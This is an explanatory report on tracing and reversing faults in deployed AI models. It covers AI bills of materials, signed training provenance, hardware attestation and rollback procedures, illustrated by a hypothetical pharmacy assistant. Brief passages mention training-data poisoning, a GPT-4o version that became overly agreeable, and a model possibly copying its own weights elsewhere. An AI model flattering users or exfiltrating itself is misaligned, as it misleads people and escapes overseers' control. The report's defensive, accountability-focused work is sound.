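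The searches show which models could be affected, but the investigator still needs a deployment record to identify which one answered the customer on 14 March.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. CISA wants SBOMs to be thorough enough that readers can treat a component as absent if the inventory doesn't list it. The pharmacy can meet that standard for its own conversations, but not for the data behind base-8b unless the developer has published a list. If someone were found to have planted false medical claims in a public web dataset, the pharmacy's search would find no match, but the assistant might still have learned from that dataset through its base model. CISA therefore asks SBOM authors to say when information is missing, and whether they don't know it or are withholding it. A search could then sort models into affected, unaffected and unknown.

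### What developers disclose on Hugging Face

These searches depend on developers publishing the information, and many don't. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected details of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They created an inventory for each of these with a free tool from OWASP's GenAI Security Project. The tool reads a model's public repository, including its model card (a document describing the model's purpose, training and limitations), and writes what it finds as a CycloneDX file.

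The tool also gives each inventory a score out of 100 for completeness. It sorts the fields into five categories and awards points in proportion to the number of fields present:

points for a category = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × maximum points

For example, the metadata category has five fields and is worth 20 points. Nearly every inventory included two of those fields, the model's purpose and its supplier, and so earned 2 ÷ 5 × 20 = 8 points.

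| Category | Maximum points | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic information about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

The tool adds up an inventory's points, then deducts 10% of the total if two or three "critical" fields are missing and 20% if four or more are. It deducts a further 5% if at least five "important" fields are missing.

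The average final score was 54.31. The averages in the table add up to 57.0, about 5% more, which suggests that most inventories received only the smallest penalty. Scores varied little. Half were between 50.9 and 58.1, and the highest was 68.7.

About 73% of the inventories gave a licence and 59% linked to a source code repository, but only 39% named any dataset. A search for a tainted dataset could therefore succeed for at most four in ten of these models, and probably fewer, because a developer who names one dataset may have used others without naming them. Technical limitations appeared in 17% of the inventories and safety risk assessments in 10%.

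A dataset was named for 65% of the models with a link to a research paper, compared with 35% of the rest. Developers who write papers may document their work more thoroughly, in which case adding a link wouldn't improve the rest of the record.

The score is a rough measure. The required fields include the format's name and the inventory's serial number, which the tool fills in itself, so every inventory starts with 20 points for information that isn't about the model. The tool also counts a field as present whatever it contains. Almost every inventory had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

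The tool may have caused some of the gaps. None of the nearly 98,000 inventories contained the model's intended use or ethical considerations. Intended use is a standard part of a model card, so its absence from every inventory most likely means the tool failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's limitations may have affected which fields appeared. They checked 100 inventories by hand, but only to confirm that they had recorded the tool's scores correctly.

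The tool could read only what developers had made public, so a company could score badly even if it kept a full inventory for itself and its customers. The study also didn't cover private models or ones outside Hugging Face. The results therefore show how much an outsider, such as the pharmacy when it chose its base model, can find out from public repositories, not how good developers' own records are.

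A high score wouldn't guarantee that the pharmacy's searches worked, either. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report on don't include the base model or a digest of the files. Many of the 269 models with the top score are compressed copies in the GGUF format, and Liu and Tsai found no popular repository of such copies with enough detail to repeat the compression. An inventory that listed only a digest, the exact ancestor and the datasets would be more useful for tracing a fault than a higher-scoring one that lacked all three.

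### Checking what suppliers claim

Even an inventory that looks complete is only a set of claims by whoever wrote it. A supplier might forget a dataset, or leave one out because it had no right to use it. Signing the inventory doesn't solve this. CISA recommends that authors sign their SBOMs, but it treats accuracy and completeness as separate from signing.

Readers can check some entries against other evidence. For ordinary software, CISA suggests using source code repositories or tools that analyse finished programs to find components missing from the list. Bennet describes a demonstration tool that gathers a model's details from its paper, code and repository and flags contradictions, such as two different licences. This can expose careless mistakes, but not a dataset that the developer never mentioned. Nobody can list a model's training data by analysing its weights, as an analyst can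 list the components of a finished program.

Digests let the investigator check more of the entries. The root digest in the pharmacy's record already ties that record to one set of model files. A dataset's digest ties it to one set of training data in the same way, and the pharmacy can publish that digest without publishing its customers' conversations. If the investigator later gets access to the conversations, the pharmacy can't pass off a cleaned-up copy as the original, because the copy's digest wouldn't match the published one.

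Exact matching can miss models trained on an almost identical dataset. If the pharmacy deletes one conversation at a customer's request, the dataset gets a completely new digest, and a search for the old one will miss models trained on the new version. Inventories therefore need to record the lineage of datasets as well as models, and the G7 list includes an element for this.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format called the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, which has separate records for the training data, the training code, the settings, the weights and the software that runs the model. Every record contains a digest and a signature and refers to the records it depends on. Someone checking the pharmacy's assistant would start with the running system, follow the references back to the weights and then to the conversations, and compare the digest at every step.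 If anyone had altered the stored conversations after the pharmacy signed their record, the last comparison would fail.

The same links help with faults in software. If someone reports a vulnerability in a library used for training, the pharmacy can find the training code that includes the library, and then every model that code produced. An ordinary SBOM would only show which programs contain the library.

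Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with CycloneDX, SPDX and model cards, and argue that the existing formats can't be used to verify whether datasets or weights have changed. They are right about model cards, which are mostly prose, but they underrate the other two. SPDX can link a model to its training data, and a CycloneDX record can include digests for both, as the pharmacy's does. TAIBOM differs mainly in making the digests and signatures compulsory, whereas authors can leave them out of the older formats, as the official examples do. That change is worthwhile, but SPDX and CycloneDX could get much of the benefit by making more fields mandatory, without companies having to adopt a third format.

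TAIBOM doesn't fully answer the objection about honesty. Its digests can show that a dataset hasn't changed since the supplier signed the record, but not that the supplier trained the model on that dataset or that it used no other data. A supplier that left out an embarrassing dataset could still produce records in which every signature was valid and every digest matched. Safronov and colleagues themselves caution that "trusted" doesn't mean completely secure.

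The objection has less force when operators keep inventories of their own models. The pharmacy knows which conversations it used and gains nothing by deceiving itself. Its records are more likely to be wrong because someone retrained the model and forgot to update the file. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every release, which is easiest if the software that builds the release also writes the inventory. Some tools write the inventory during training. One of them, AIBoMGen, records the datasets and their digests and signs the result, so the inventory doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

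## The case for proving how a model was made

The pharmacy's inventory lists version 2 of the support conversations as the February assistant's training data. If the customer sued, someone at the pharmacy could edit that entry to name a cleaner dataset, sign the new file and give it to the investigator. The investigator couldn't detect the change by examining the weights or repeating the training. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* warns that auditors face this problem with AI models in general, even when developers publish the code and data.

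People who hold the strictest of the four views therefore want the machinery that trains and serves a model to produce the evidence as it works. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) object in *AIBoMGen* that model cards contain only what developers choose to write. They add that tools that compile an inventory from a public repository must assume the uploaded model came from the training its developer describes. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) report that different tools often produce different inventories for the same files, and that an attacker can forge an unsigned inventory. A signature would prevent the forgery, but a dishonest developer can still sign a false record. This is a weakness in CoSAI's proposal that producers sign claims about their own models.

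### Build provenance

Engineers have a similar problem with ordinary software, because users can't easily tell which source code a finished program came from. Their answer is build provenance, a signed record of who ran which code on which inputs to produce which output. The record usually takes the form of an in-toto statement, the same format that OpenSSF's signing tool uses for manifests. A framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what the statement should contain. For the pharmacy's February training run, an SLSA record would include:

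- the output, which is the February assistant with root digest 9b1f;
- the type of job and the settings the pharmacy chose for it;
- the inputs and their digests, including the training script, the conversations (71d0) and the base model (commit 4e7d);
- the service that ran the job, called the builder, and the times the job started and finished.

A company can also write an in-toto policy that sets the order of the steps and who may carry out each one. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that anyone checking the records would then notice a skipped step. *SLSA for Models*, a demonstration from the Sigstore project, creates such records for models trained on GitHub's and Google's build services.

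Build provenance has two weak points. The list of inputs may be incomplete, since *package v1*, the documentation for one of in-toto's software libraries, describes its completeness as only "best effort". The record's accuracy also depends on the builder's honesty. An early version of the SLSA format stated that there is "no option but to trust the builder". If the pharmacy trains the assistant on its own server, the pharmacy is the builder, and an administrator could change the record before the server signs it.

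### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into or alter while a program is running there. It strengthens build provenance in four steps:

1. The processor hashes the training program before starting it.
2. The program hashes its inputs as it reads them, trains the model and hashes the result.
3. The hardware signs a statement, called a quote, that contains all these hashes. The signing key never leaves the hardware, and the manufacturer certifies it.
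4. The investigator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the program's hash with that of a training program whose code experts have inspected.

If an administrator had altered the program to misreport the dataset, the program's hash wouldn't match. The investigator no longer has to trust the pharmacy, but does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who inspected the program.

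Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. Others, such as Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can use ordinary software without rewriting it. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an older kind of chip, records and signs hashes of the software a machine loads, but it doesn't shield a running program from the rest of the machine.

### Four systems that record training

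AIBoMGen, from Ghent University, doesn't need special hardware. It trains models on a separate platform, so that the record doesn't come from the developer. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto record and a CycloneDX inventory. Developers can't run their own code, because it could falsify the record. The prototype offers only a few approved kinds of training, for classifying data or predicting values from tables and images, so the pharmacy couldn't use it for a chat assistant. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

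In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) describe a system built on SGX that uses a separate protected program for each kind of claim. One program signs statistics about a dataset, such as the ratio of men to women. Others sign the link between a model and its training data, a model's score on a test, or the link between one question and one answer. A reader can combine these claims, for example to establish that an answer came from a model with a certain test score. They tested the system on small classifiers with at most 15 million parameters (individual weights), running without graphics processors.

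Atlas, from Intel's research laboratory, tracks a model through several steps and companies. Software inside a TDX virtual machine records each step, and each record includes the hash of the records for that step's inputs. The records go into a transparency log built on Sigstore's, so later deletions can be detected. Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas by fine-tuning two fairly small language models.

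Mithril Security's AICert uses a TPM on a rented cloud machine. According to the company's *AICert tech overview*, it starts a fixed set of software, hashes the inputs, fine-tunes the model, hashes the result and requests a signed quote from the cloud provider. AICert's software can check the standard parts of the quote automatically, but users have to compare the hashes of the training inputs themselves. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* says that for some files these are SHA-1 hashes. SHA-1 is a poor choice because researchers showed years ago how to make two different files with the same hash, so a dishonest developer could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that match.

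| System | What the reader has to trust | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator, software and signing key | About 0.4 seconds per training run |
| Laminator | Intel's hardware, and whoever approved the measuring programs | At most 0.32% for training, 40% to 3,955% for a single answer |
| Atlas | Intel's hardware, the log's operator and whoever checks the records | Under 8% for training, in preliminary tests |
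| AICert | The cloud provider and AICert's own software | No figure in its documentation |

Laminator's 3,955% overhead is so high because it was measured on a tiny model that answers in less than a thousandth of a second, while the hardware took about 30 milliseconds to sign. Few people using a chat assistant would notice that delay. Duddu and colleagues also had the hardware certify an ordinary signing key once, then used that key to sign every answer. By their timings, this reduced the overhead to between 17% and 117%.

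None of these tests involved a model like the pharmacy's, which has about 8 billion parameters, but *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) tested language models of about that size. It used TDX together with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor that can also sign a statement of its configuration. Fine-tuning took at most 2.3% longer. A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the system hashed the 15 GB model first. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227, a much smaller relative increase, because the system hashed the model only once. A server that kept the model in protected memory could use one hashing for many more customers. These comparisons leave out the slowdown from TDX itself, but Spoczynski and colleagues cite tests in which protected hardware slowed Llama 2 by less than 10%.

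Large datasets need a different kind of hash because they often don't fit in protected memory. The training program reads their records from an ordinary disk in random order, so someone could swap a record after the program has checked the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the hashes, keeping only the remainder after division by a very large prime number. In a toy version with the prime 101, three records that hash to 5, 7 and 11 give 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 whatever order the program reads them in. Replacing the second record with one that hashes to 8 changes the remainder to 36. The real system also includes each record's position in its hash, so moving records on the disk changes the result too.

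This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record. It increased the training time for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 401 to 425 minutes. Preparing a dataset involves much less work per record, so the time rose proportionally more, from 236 to 379 seconds.

### Binding each answer to a model

The customer's case depends on a single answer, and three of the four systems don't cover individual answers. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to every answer. When the server starts, it gets a signing key, and a deployment record ties that key to the digest of the weights. The server then signs each answer together with the digests of the question and the weights, the time, and a number it uses only once, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.

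The proposal has no official standing. Sharif submitted it in March 2026 as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft. This one expired on 2 October 2026, and no newer version seems to have appeared. Another individual IETF draft is narrower. It covers receipts for single answers produced inside a TEE, but not the links back to training.

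The record formats in Sharif's draft also have no field for safety filters or sampling settings, even though the draft is supposed to tie each answer to the "deployment configuration". If the pharmacy had loosened its drug-interaction filter on 13 March, the signed answers from before and after the change would list the same weights and deployment.

### One chain for the pharmacy's assistant

Suppose the pharmacy had used such a chain from February onwards, and that the compressed assistant on its servers has the digest c3e8. The investigator would find five records:

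| Record | What it ties together | What the investigator couldn't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The individual conversations and the digest 71d0 | Whether a particular conversation was in the dataset |
| Fine-tuning | Dataset 71d0, base model 4e7d, the training program and the finished model 9b1f | Which data the assistant learned from |
| Compression | Model 9b1f and compressed model c3e8 | Whether the model on the server came from the February training |
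| Deployment | Compressed model c3e8 and the key that signs answers | Which model the server was running when it used that key |
| Answer | The customer's question, the reply, the time and c3e8 | Which model wrote the reply |

The investigator starts with the reply the customer received and works backwards. The reply's signature leads to the deployment record, which identifies c3e8 as the model on the server. The compression record connects c3e8 to 9b1f, and the fine-tuning record connects 9b1f to version 2 of the conversations. The investigator can then read those conversations and look for the wrong advice. The pharmacy has to keep the conversations and the exact text of the question and reply, because the records contain only their digests.

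Some missing records are easier to replace than others. Without the compression record, the investigator could compress 9b1f again and check whether the result is c3e8, provided the pharmacy had noted the exact software and settings. Without the fine-tuning record, repeating the fine-tuning wouldn't help, because the new weights would differ. The investigator would know which model gave the advice but would have only the pharmacy's word for what data that model was fine-tuned on. Without the answer record, the remaining records might describe a different model from the one that answered the customer, especially during a canary release.

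Even the complete chain stops at the base model, because only its developer could supply records of the earlier training.

### Can people trust the hardware?

Researchers have extracted secret keys from protected hardware through side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing. Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign a statement about training that never happened. Duddu and colleagues accept that a leaked key would undermine their system, but they leave the problem to manufacturers. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks from the threats they consider, and Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks.

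That exclusion matters most when the suspect owns the machine, because the pharmacy could open its own server and tamper with it. If it rented a protected machine from a cloud company instead, it would need that company's help for a physical attack, so forging a record would take at least two dishonest parties. A record from the rented machine is still much stronger evidence than a file that one employee can edit.

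Another possibility is to replace the hardware with a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. However, the proofs that Chantasantitam and colleagues cite are far too slow for large models. One took about 15 minutes for a single training step of VGG11, an image classifier with a tiny fraction of the pharmacy model's parameters.

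### Trade secrets and private data

Companies worry that detailed training records would reveal their methods or their customers' data. The records mostly contain digests, and nobody can reconstruct a dataset from those. Digests of short or predictable text are less safe. Someone who saw the digest of a customer's question could hash thousands of likely questions about medicines until one matched, because Sharif's draft doesn't add a secret value to the question before hashing it. The pharmacy would need to add one or keep those digests private.

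Sometimes the investigator needs to see part of the data, which selective disclosure allows. Under Sharif's draft, the developer hashes every document, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains. To prove that one conversation was in the dataset, the pharmacy reveals that conversation and the digests needed to recompute the final value. In the draft's example of 15 million documents, about 24 digests are enough.

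This method can prove that a document is in the dataset, but not that one is absent. If the investigator asks whether any conversation recommended combining the two medicines, the pharmacy could show only harmless ones. Laminator's approach suits that question better, because a protected program could search the whole dataset and sign the number of matches. The investigator would need to inspect only the search program. The search would still miss advice phrased in a way the program's author hadn't thought of.

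### Training on thousands of machines

The largest published tests of these methods are far smaller than frontier training runs, which may use many thousands of processors in several data centres. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned models on one graphics processor, and the only model they trained from scratch had 124 million parameters. Their method of multiplying hashes should help with larger jobs, because each machine can hash its own share of the data and the system can multiply the results. They leave open how to check thousands of separate records and what to do when some of the machines can't be trusted. Spoczynski and colleagues also leave training across many machines to future work.

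For now, this objection is a strong argument against requiring full proof from developers of frontier models, but it is much weaker for the pharmacy, whose fine-tuning is about the size of the jobs in these tests.

Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* presents its tool, AICert, as a way for providers to prove that a model wasn't trained on copyrighted or biased data. AICert covers fine-tuning, so its certificate can support that claim only for the data added at that stage. A developer could train a model on such data without keeping records, then use AICert to fine-tune it as the base model. The certificate would still be valid, and the only warning would be that the base model had no records of its own.

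### Poisoned data with perfect records

An attestation shows which data a developer used, but the data may still be harmful. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in the right format would pass all of AIBoMGen's checks. Sharif's draft includes a field for the results of screening for poisoned data, but the record's signer fills it in. The draft also cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of every size tested, so even careful screening could miss them among millions.

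Supporters reply that the records become useful once someone discovers the problem. Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, after developers had used it. With attested training records, investigators could identify the models trained on the affected version without relying on each developer's memory or honesty. In the pharmacy's case, the chain would lead staff to the affected models in April, but it wouldn't have protected the customer in March.

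## The case for being able to return quickly to an earlier version

Suppose that on 5 March a pharmacist had read one of the February assistant's answers about combining medicines and recognised it as wrong. The pharmacy could have protected the customer who asked on 14 March by ceasing to serve that version within nine days, even without knowing where the mistake came from. People who prioritise fast withdrawal expect many serious faults to be discovered like this, after release.

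*Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for dealing with dangerous models, says developers should expect to find some problems only after release, because tests can't cover every use and some harms take time to appear. People also find ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools, so the original tests may have covered a weaker system than the one in use. It recommends that developers prepare a range of responses, from blocking individual users or switching off features to returning to an earlier model or shutting the model down. These work only while the developer controls the model, because developers can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

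Three years later, responses to AI incidents were still "fragmented and sometimes improvised", according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). It calls for standard playbooks and for tools that can automatically return a system to a checkpoint known to be safe.

### Going back before finding the cause

Much of the case comes from site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, says that when a team at Google reasonably suspects that its new release is at fault, it rolls the release back before investigating. Hilton adds that hurried repairs at Google have often failed or made things worse, because engineers write and test them under pressure.

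In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) writes that engineers can roll back without fully understanding the fault. She would judge a team by how soon it stops the harm to users, not by how soon it finds a permanent fix.

The case for quick rollback is stronger for models than for ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes correct a line of code in minutes. Changing a model's answers about two medicines, for example, usually takes further training, which may alter other answers, so the team has to test the whole model again.

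But rolling back is only the last part of the delay:

bad answers = bad answers per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to roll back)

In the pharmacy's case, three weeks (30,240 minutes) passed between the advice and the investigation, so a slow rollback of 200 minutes would add less than 1%. Being able to roll back easily can also shorten the decision, since staff don't have to wait for proof. It doesn't help with a fault that nobody has noticed. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* that a six-hour canary release to 5% of users won't reveal a problem that surfaces only in complaints three weeks later. Operators therefore need to keep monitoring a release, and keep the previous version, long after the canary period ends.

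### How a rollback works

For the pharmacy, a rollback would have seven steps:

1. **Choose the target.** The February assistant learned from version 2 of the conversations and the January one from version 1, so January is the natural choice if version 1 is free of the wrong advice. If the fault were in the base model, which both share, going back to January wouldn't help.
2. **Check the digest.** Staff compare the stored files with the signed manifest, in case someone has altered or damaged them.
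3. **Load or wake the model.** The server copies the weights into its graphics processors and starts the inference engine, or wakes a copy it has kept ready. Staff try a few questions before any customer does.
4. **Shift traffic.** The router sends new conversations to the January assistant.
5. **Drain open sessions.** Conversations already under way finish on the February assistant or move across.
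6. **Clear caches.** The operator deletes stored results that came from the February assistant.
7. **Confirm by test.** Staff repeat the question that went wrong through the same website that customers use, and check that no server is still running the February version.

Steps 5 and 6 are harder for a chat assistant than for most websites. The engine stores intermediate results from each conversation in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. *OServe* (2026), a system that rearranges models across processors, lets short conversations finish where they are and moves long ones together with their caches. It can move the caches because all its copies have the same weights.

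A rollback changes the model's weights, and Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LiveLoRA* that reusing cache entries from another version of an adapter mixes the two versions. The usual remedy is to discard the cache and have the model reread every open conversation, which takes longer as the conversations grow. For adapters built in a particular way, Huang and colleagues found a method of converting the cache instead, but it makes text generation about 4.8% slower.

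If the fault is dangerous, the pharmacy shouldn't let open conversations finish on the February assistant. Moving them to the January assistant is also risky, because the transcript still contains the wrong advice and the January assistant may rely on it. Starting a new conversation is safer. The website may also keep ready-made answers to common questions, which would remain after the rollback unless staff deleted them.

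### Four methods compared

| Method | What the operator changes | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repointing an alias | Which version a name refers to | Seconds, if the earlier version is still running | Customers may not know that anything changed |
| Standby fleet | Which of two complete sets of machines receives the traffic | Seconds | The second set ties up hardware |
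| Rolling replacement | The version on each machine, a few machines at a time | Minutes to hours | Both versions answer customers in the meantime |
| Prompt or filter change | The text or rules around the model | Seconds to minutes | The fault remains in the weights |

Repointing an alias takes little work but can leave a poor record. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. The name stayed the same throughout, and *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that it is still unclear which version caused the problem and which one replaced it. Repointing also doesn't help customers who call the faulty snapshot by its own name, since they have to switch to another name themselves.

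With a standby fleet, the operator installs the new version on a second set of machines, moves the traffic there and keeps the first set running. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes switching back as nearly instantaneous. Running both sets doubles the cost of the machines, but a company that rents them can give up the first set once it trusts the release. If a fault takes weeks to surface, the company may have already given up the machines it would need to switch back.

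Changing the prompt or filter is often the quickest partial remedy. The pharmacy could block every question about combining medicines and refer those customers to a pharmacist while it prepared to restore the January assistant. Some questions would still get past the filter, so the pharmacy should still complete the rollback.

Operators can also reverse a change to a safety filter without changing the model. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a service that runs each new version of a filter beside the old one instead of overwriting it. The service moves customers to the new version gradually and can move them back immediately.

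### How long loading and replacement take

At 10 GB per second, 1 TB of weights takes 100 seconds to load. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a standard tool to load the 805 GB files of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from disk in 116.8 seconds, or about 7 GB per second. Loading still took 67.4 seconds when the files were already in the server's main memory, because the tool moved tens of thousands of small pieces separately. Zhu and colleagues reduced this to 2.1 seconds by packing the weights into large blocks. The 2.1 seconds excludes the disk read, which their system does beforehand in the background, so an operator could load an earlier version this quickly only if it was already in memory.

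Starting a model involves more than loading its weights. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed a model with 7 billion parameters, close in size to the pharmacy's. It took 74.3 seconds to start, of which loading the weights took 6.9. The engine spent most of the rest compiling the model for the processor, measuring memory and setting itself up.

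Kim and colleagues used a server that had never run the model. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) kept compiled code from earlier runs. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the stage that includes loading took 58 of 107 seconds. Operators can therefore save time by storing the compiled code with the old version. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this code took up 34 MB and saved 27 seconds. But the engine can reuse it only with the same software, so the pharmacy might have to compile again if it has upgraded since January.

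Yuan and colleagues measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models with under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with near 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with above 400 billion.

A large service runs many copies of a model. If the operator rolls back a bad version by replacing 5% of the copies every ten minutes, the rollback takes 200 minutes. Each ten-minute round allows time for a large model to start, open sessions to finish and staff to check the result. The bad version's share of the traffic falls steadily over the 200 minutes, so it gives about as many answers as it would in 100 minutes of normal service. Replacing 20% at a time would take only 50 minutes, but a fifth of the machines would be out of service throughout.

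Operators can't always avoid this by starting the old version while the new one is still running. *ShuntServe* (2026) explains that two engines on the same processors each load their own weights and reserve their own working memory, and together they need more memory than the processors have. The second engine can't start until the first has stopped.

A warm standby, with the old version already loaded on other processors, removes nearly all of the wait but ties up as much hardware as it protects. There are cheaper arrangements:

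- **Sleeping models.** The inference engine vLLM can move an idle model's weights into ordinary memory. According to vLLM's *Sleep Mode*, this frees 90% or more of the processor's memory in the best case. vLLM (2025) presents it as a way for two models to take turns on one processor without a reload of 30 to 100 seconds or more at each switch.
- **Replacing weights in a running engine.** *Checkpoint Engine*, a tool for this, updates a model with a trillion parameters across thousands of processors in about 20 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares three ways to move about 1 TB of weights: several minutes through disk, about 50 seconds by broadcast and about 1.2 seconds by direct transfer between machines.

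Developers built the second kind of tool for reinforcement learning, in which a model's weights change repeatedly while its architecture stays the same. It should work for returning from the February assistant to the January one, since both come from the same base model, but it wouldn't restore January's prompt or engine.

Some very fast recovery times don't apply to rollbacks. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports switching to a standby engine in under a second, but the standby shares the weights of the engine it replaces. That helps after a crash, when the operator wants the same model back.

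An operator may also be able to restore an old version faster than it released the new one. It releases a new version slowly to find faults before everyone is exposed to them, but the old version has already served everyone. This holds only if the old version still works with everything that has changed since.

### What makes an earlier version usable

Mace warns that far too many teams believe they have safe rollbacks and find out during an outage that they don't. A usable target needs more than a folder of old weights:

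| Requirement | What it means for the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Retained weights | The January model still exists only if the February save didn't overwrite it |
| Matching serving stack | Staff need January's prompt, tokenizer, chat template, settings and engine version |
| Current safety filters | Filters written since January have to work with the old model |
| Compatible tools and adapters | The ordering system still has to accept requests in the form the January model writes them |
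| Recent evaluation | The January model has to pass today's tests, including questions added since its release |
| Spare hardware | The inventory lists no compressed copy of the January model, and the full-size one needs about twice the memory |

The problem in the last row could delay the pharmacy most, because its staff would have to find bigger machines, or compress the January model and test it again.

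Designs for quite different systems have similar lists of what to save with an old model. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting medicine sales, keeps each old model with the data definitions and calibration it relied on, since the model file alone can't reproduce the earlier service. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds the versions of an agent's tools, its routing and the format of its saved memory.

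The second and third requirements can conflict. If the pharmacy restores everything as it was in January, it also restores January's filters and loses any protection added since. If it combines the January model with today's filters, it runs an untested combination. The second choice is usually better, but staff should test the combination before they need it. Testing is easier if they keep filters as separate, numbered components.

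Practicing rollbacks exposes other gaps. Hilton recommends that a team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks do so while the current release is healthy, then return to it. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes stricter testing for the low-level software on AI processors. Vashishtha's team moves test machines to each new release and back 20 times over four days, partly because an old version of one component may not work with a newer version of another.

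Rollbacks can fail even in systems designed for them. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested embodied agents, which control a body such as a robot's, under conditions that worsened after an upgrade. About 80% of rollbacks succeeded, and the agents only partly recovered their earlier performance. The disturbances included noisy sensors and delayed movements, which an older version can't fix, so the figure is probably a poor guide to chat assistants.

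### How long old models stay available

The pharmacy saved the February assistant on 26 February and learned of the problem around 4 April, 37 days later. If it had deleted each old model 30 days after replacing it, the January assistant would have been gone a week before the pharmacy needed it. The files take up little space, so a company of this kind can keep every version it has served. It should keep the faulty one too, because the investigator will want to examine it.

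Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to keep serving earlier versions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026, after about 22 months. After a model's retirement date, customers can't count on going back to it. If they switch to its successor a week before that date, they have only a week to find any faults, so they would do better to switch months ahead.

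In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic still retires models, because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

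Keeping a model's weights isn't enough to make a quick rollback possible. Anthropic could bring an old model back, but it would first have to find processors for it and set up software that can run it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes one exception, Claude Opus 3, which remains available to paying subscribers and, on request, to programmers. The company hasn't committed to doing this for other models.

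Keeping weights can also be risky. *On model weight preservation*, a commentary on Anthropic's promise, gives the example of a model that could help someone build biological weapons. It argues that keeping that model's weights might be reckless, since a thief could steal them or the AI could copy them elsewhere. That is a good reason for an exception in extreme cases, but it doesn't apply to most of the faults that lead operators to roll back, such as a bad habit in a pharmacy assistant.

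### When going back is worse

An older version may have a flaw that the newer one fixed. Suppose customers could trick the January assistant into revealing other people's prescriptions, and the February training stopped this. Going back would remove the wrong advice but expose prescriptions again, when the trick is already public. The pharmacy should record such flaws beside each old version, so that staff in a hurry don't overlook them. *Deployment Corrections* allows for withdrawing earlier versions along with the current one when nobody knows whether going back would solve the problem.

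Saved data causes trouble more often. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that starts compressing the data it stores, which the old version then can't read. Agents are especially prone to this problem because they save notes and plans between sessions. If the February assistant stored each customer's current medicines in a new format, the January assistant might read the list as empty and treat any combination as safe, which would be more dangerous than crashing.

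AWS avoids the problem by releasing such a change in two phases. The first version can read both formats but still writes the old one. A few days later, once every server is running the first version, a second version starts writing the new format. Engineers can go back from the second version to the first without losing data, but not to any earlier version. Hilton recommends the same approach for databases.

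Old software can also mishandle new instructions. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* quotes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings on a 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. A technician left old code on one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function no longer in use. On the server with the old code, the setting still activated that function, which sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Knight was running mixed versions because its upgrade was incomplete, but a rolling replacement creates the same mixture on purpose, whether upgrading or rolling back.

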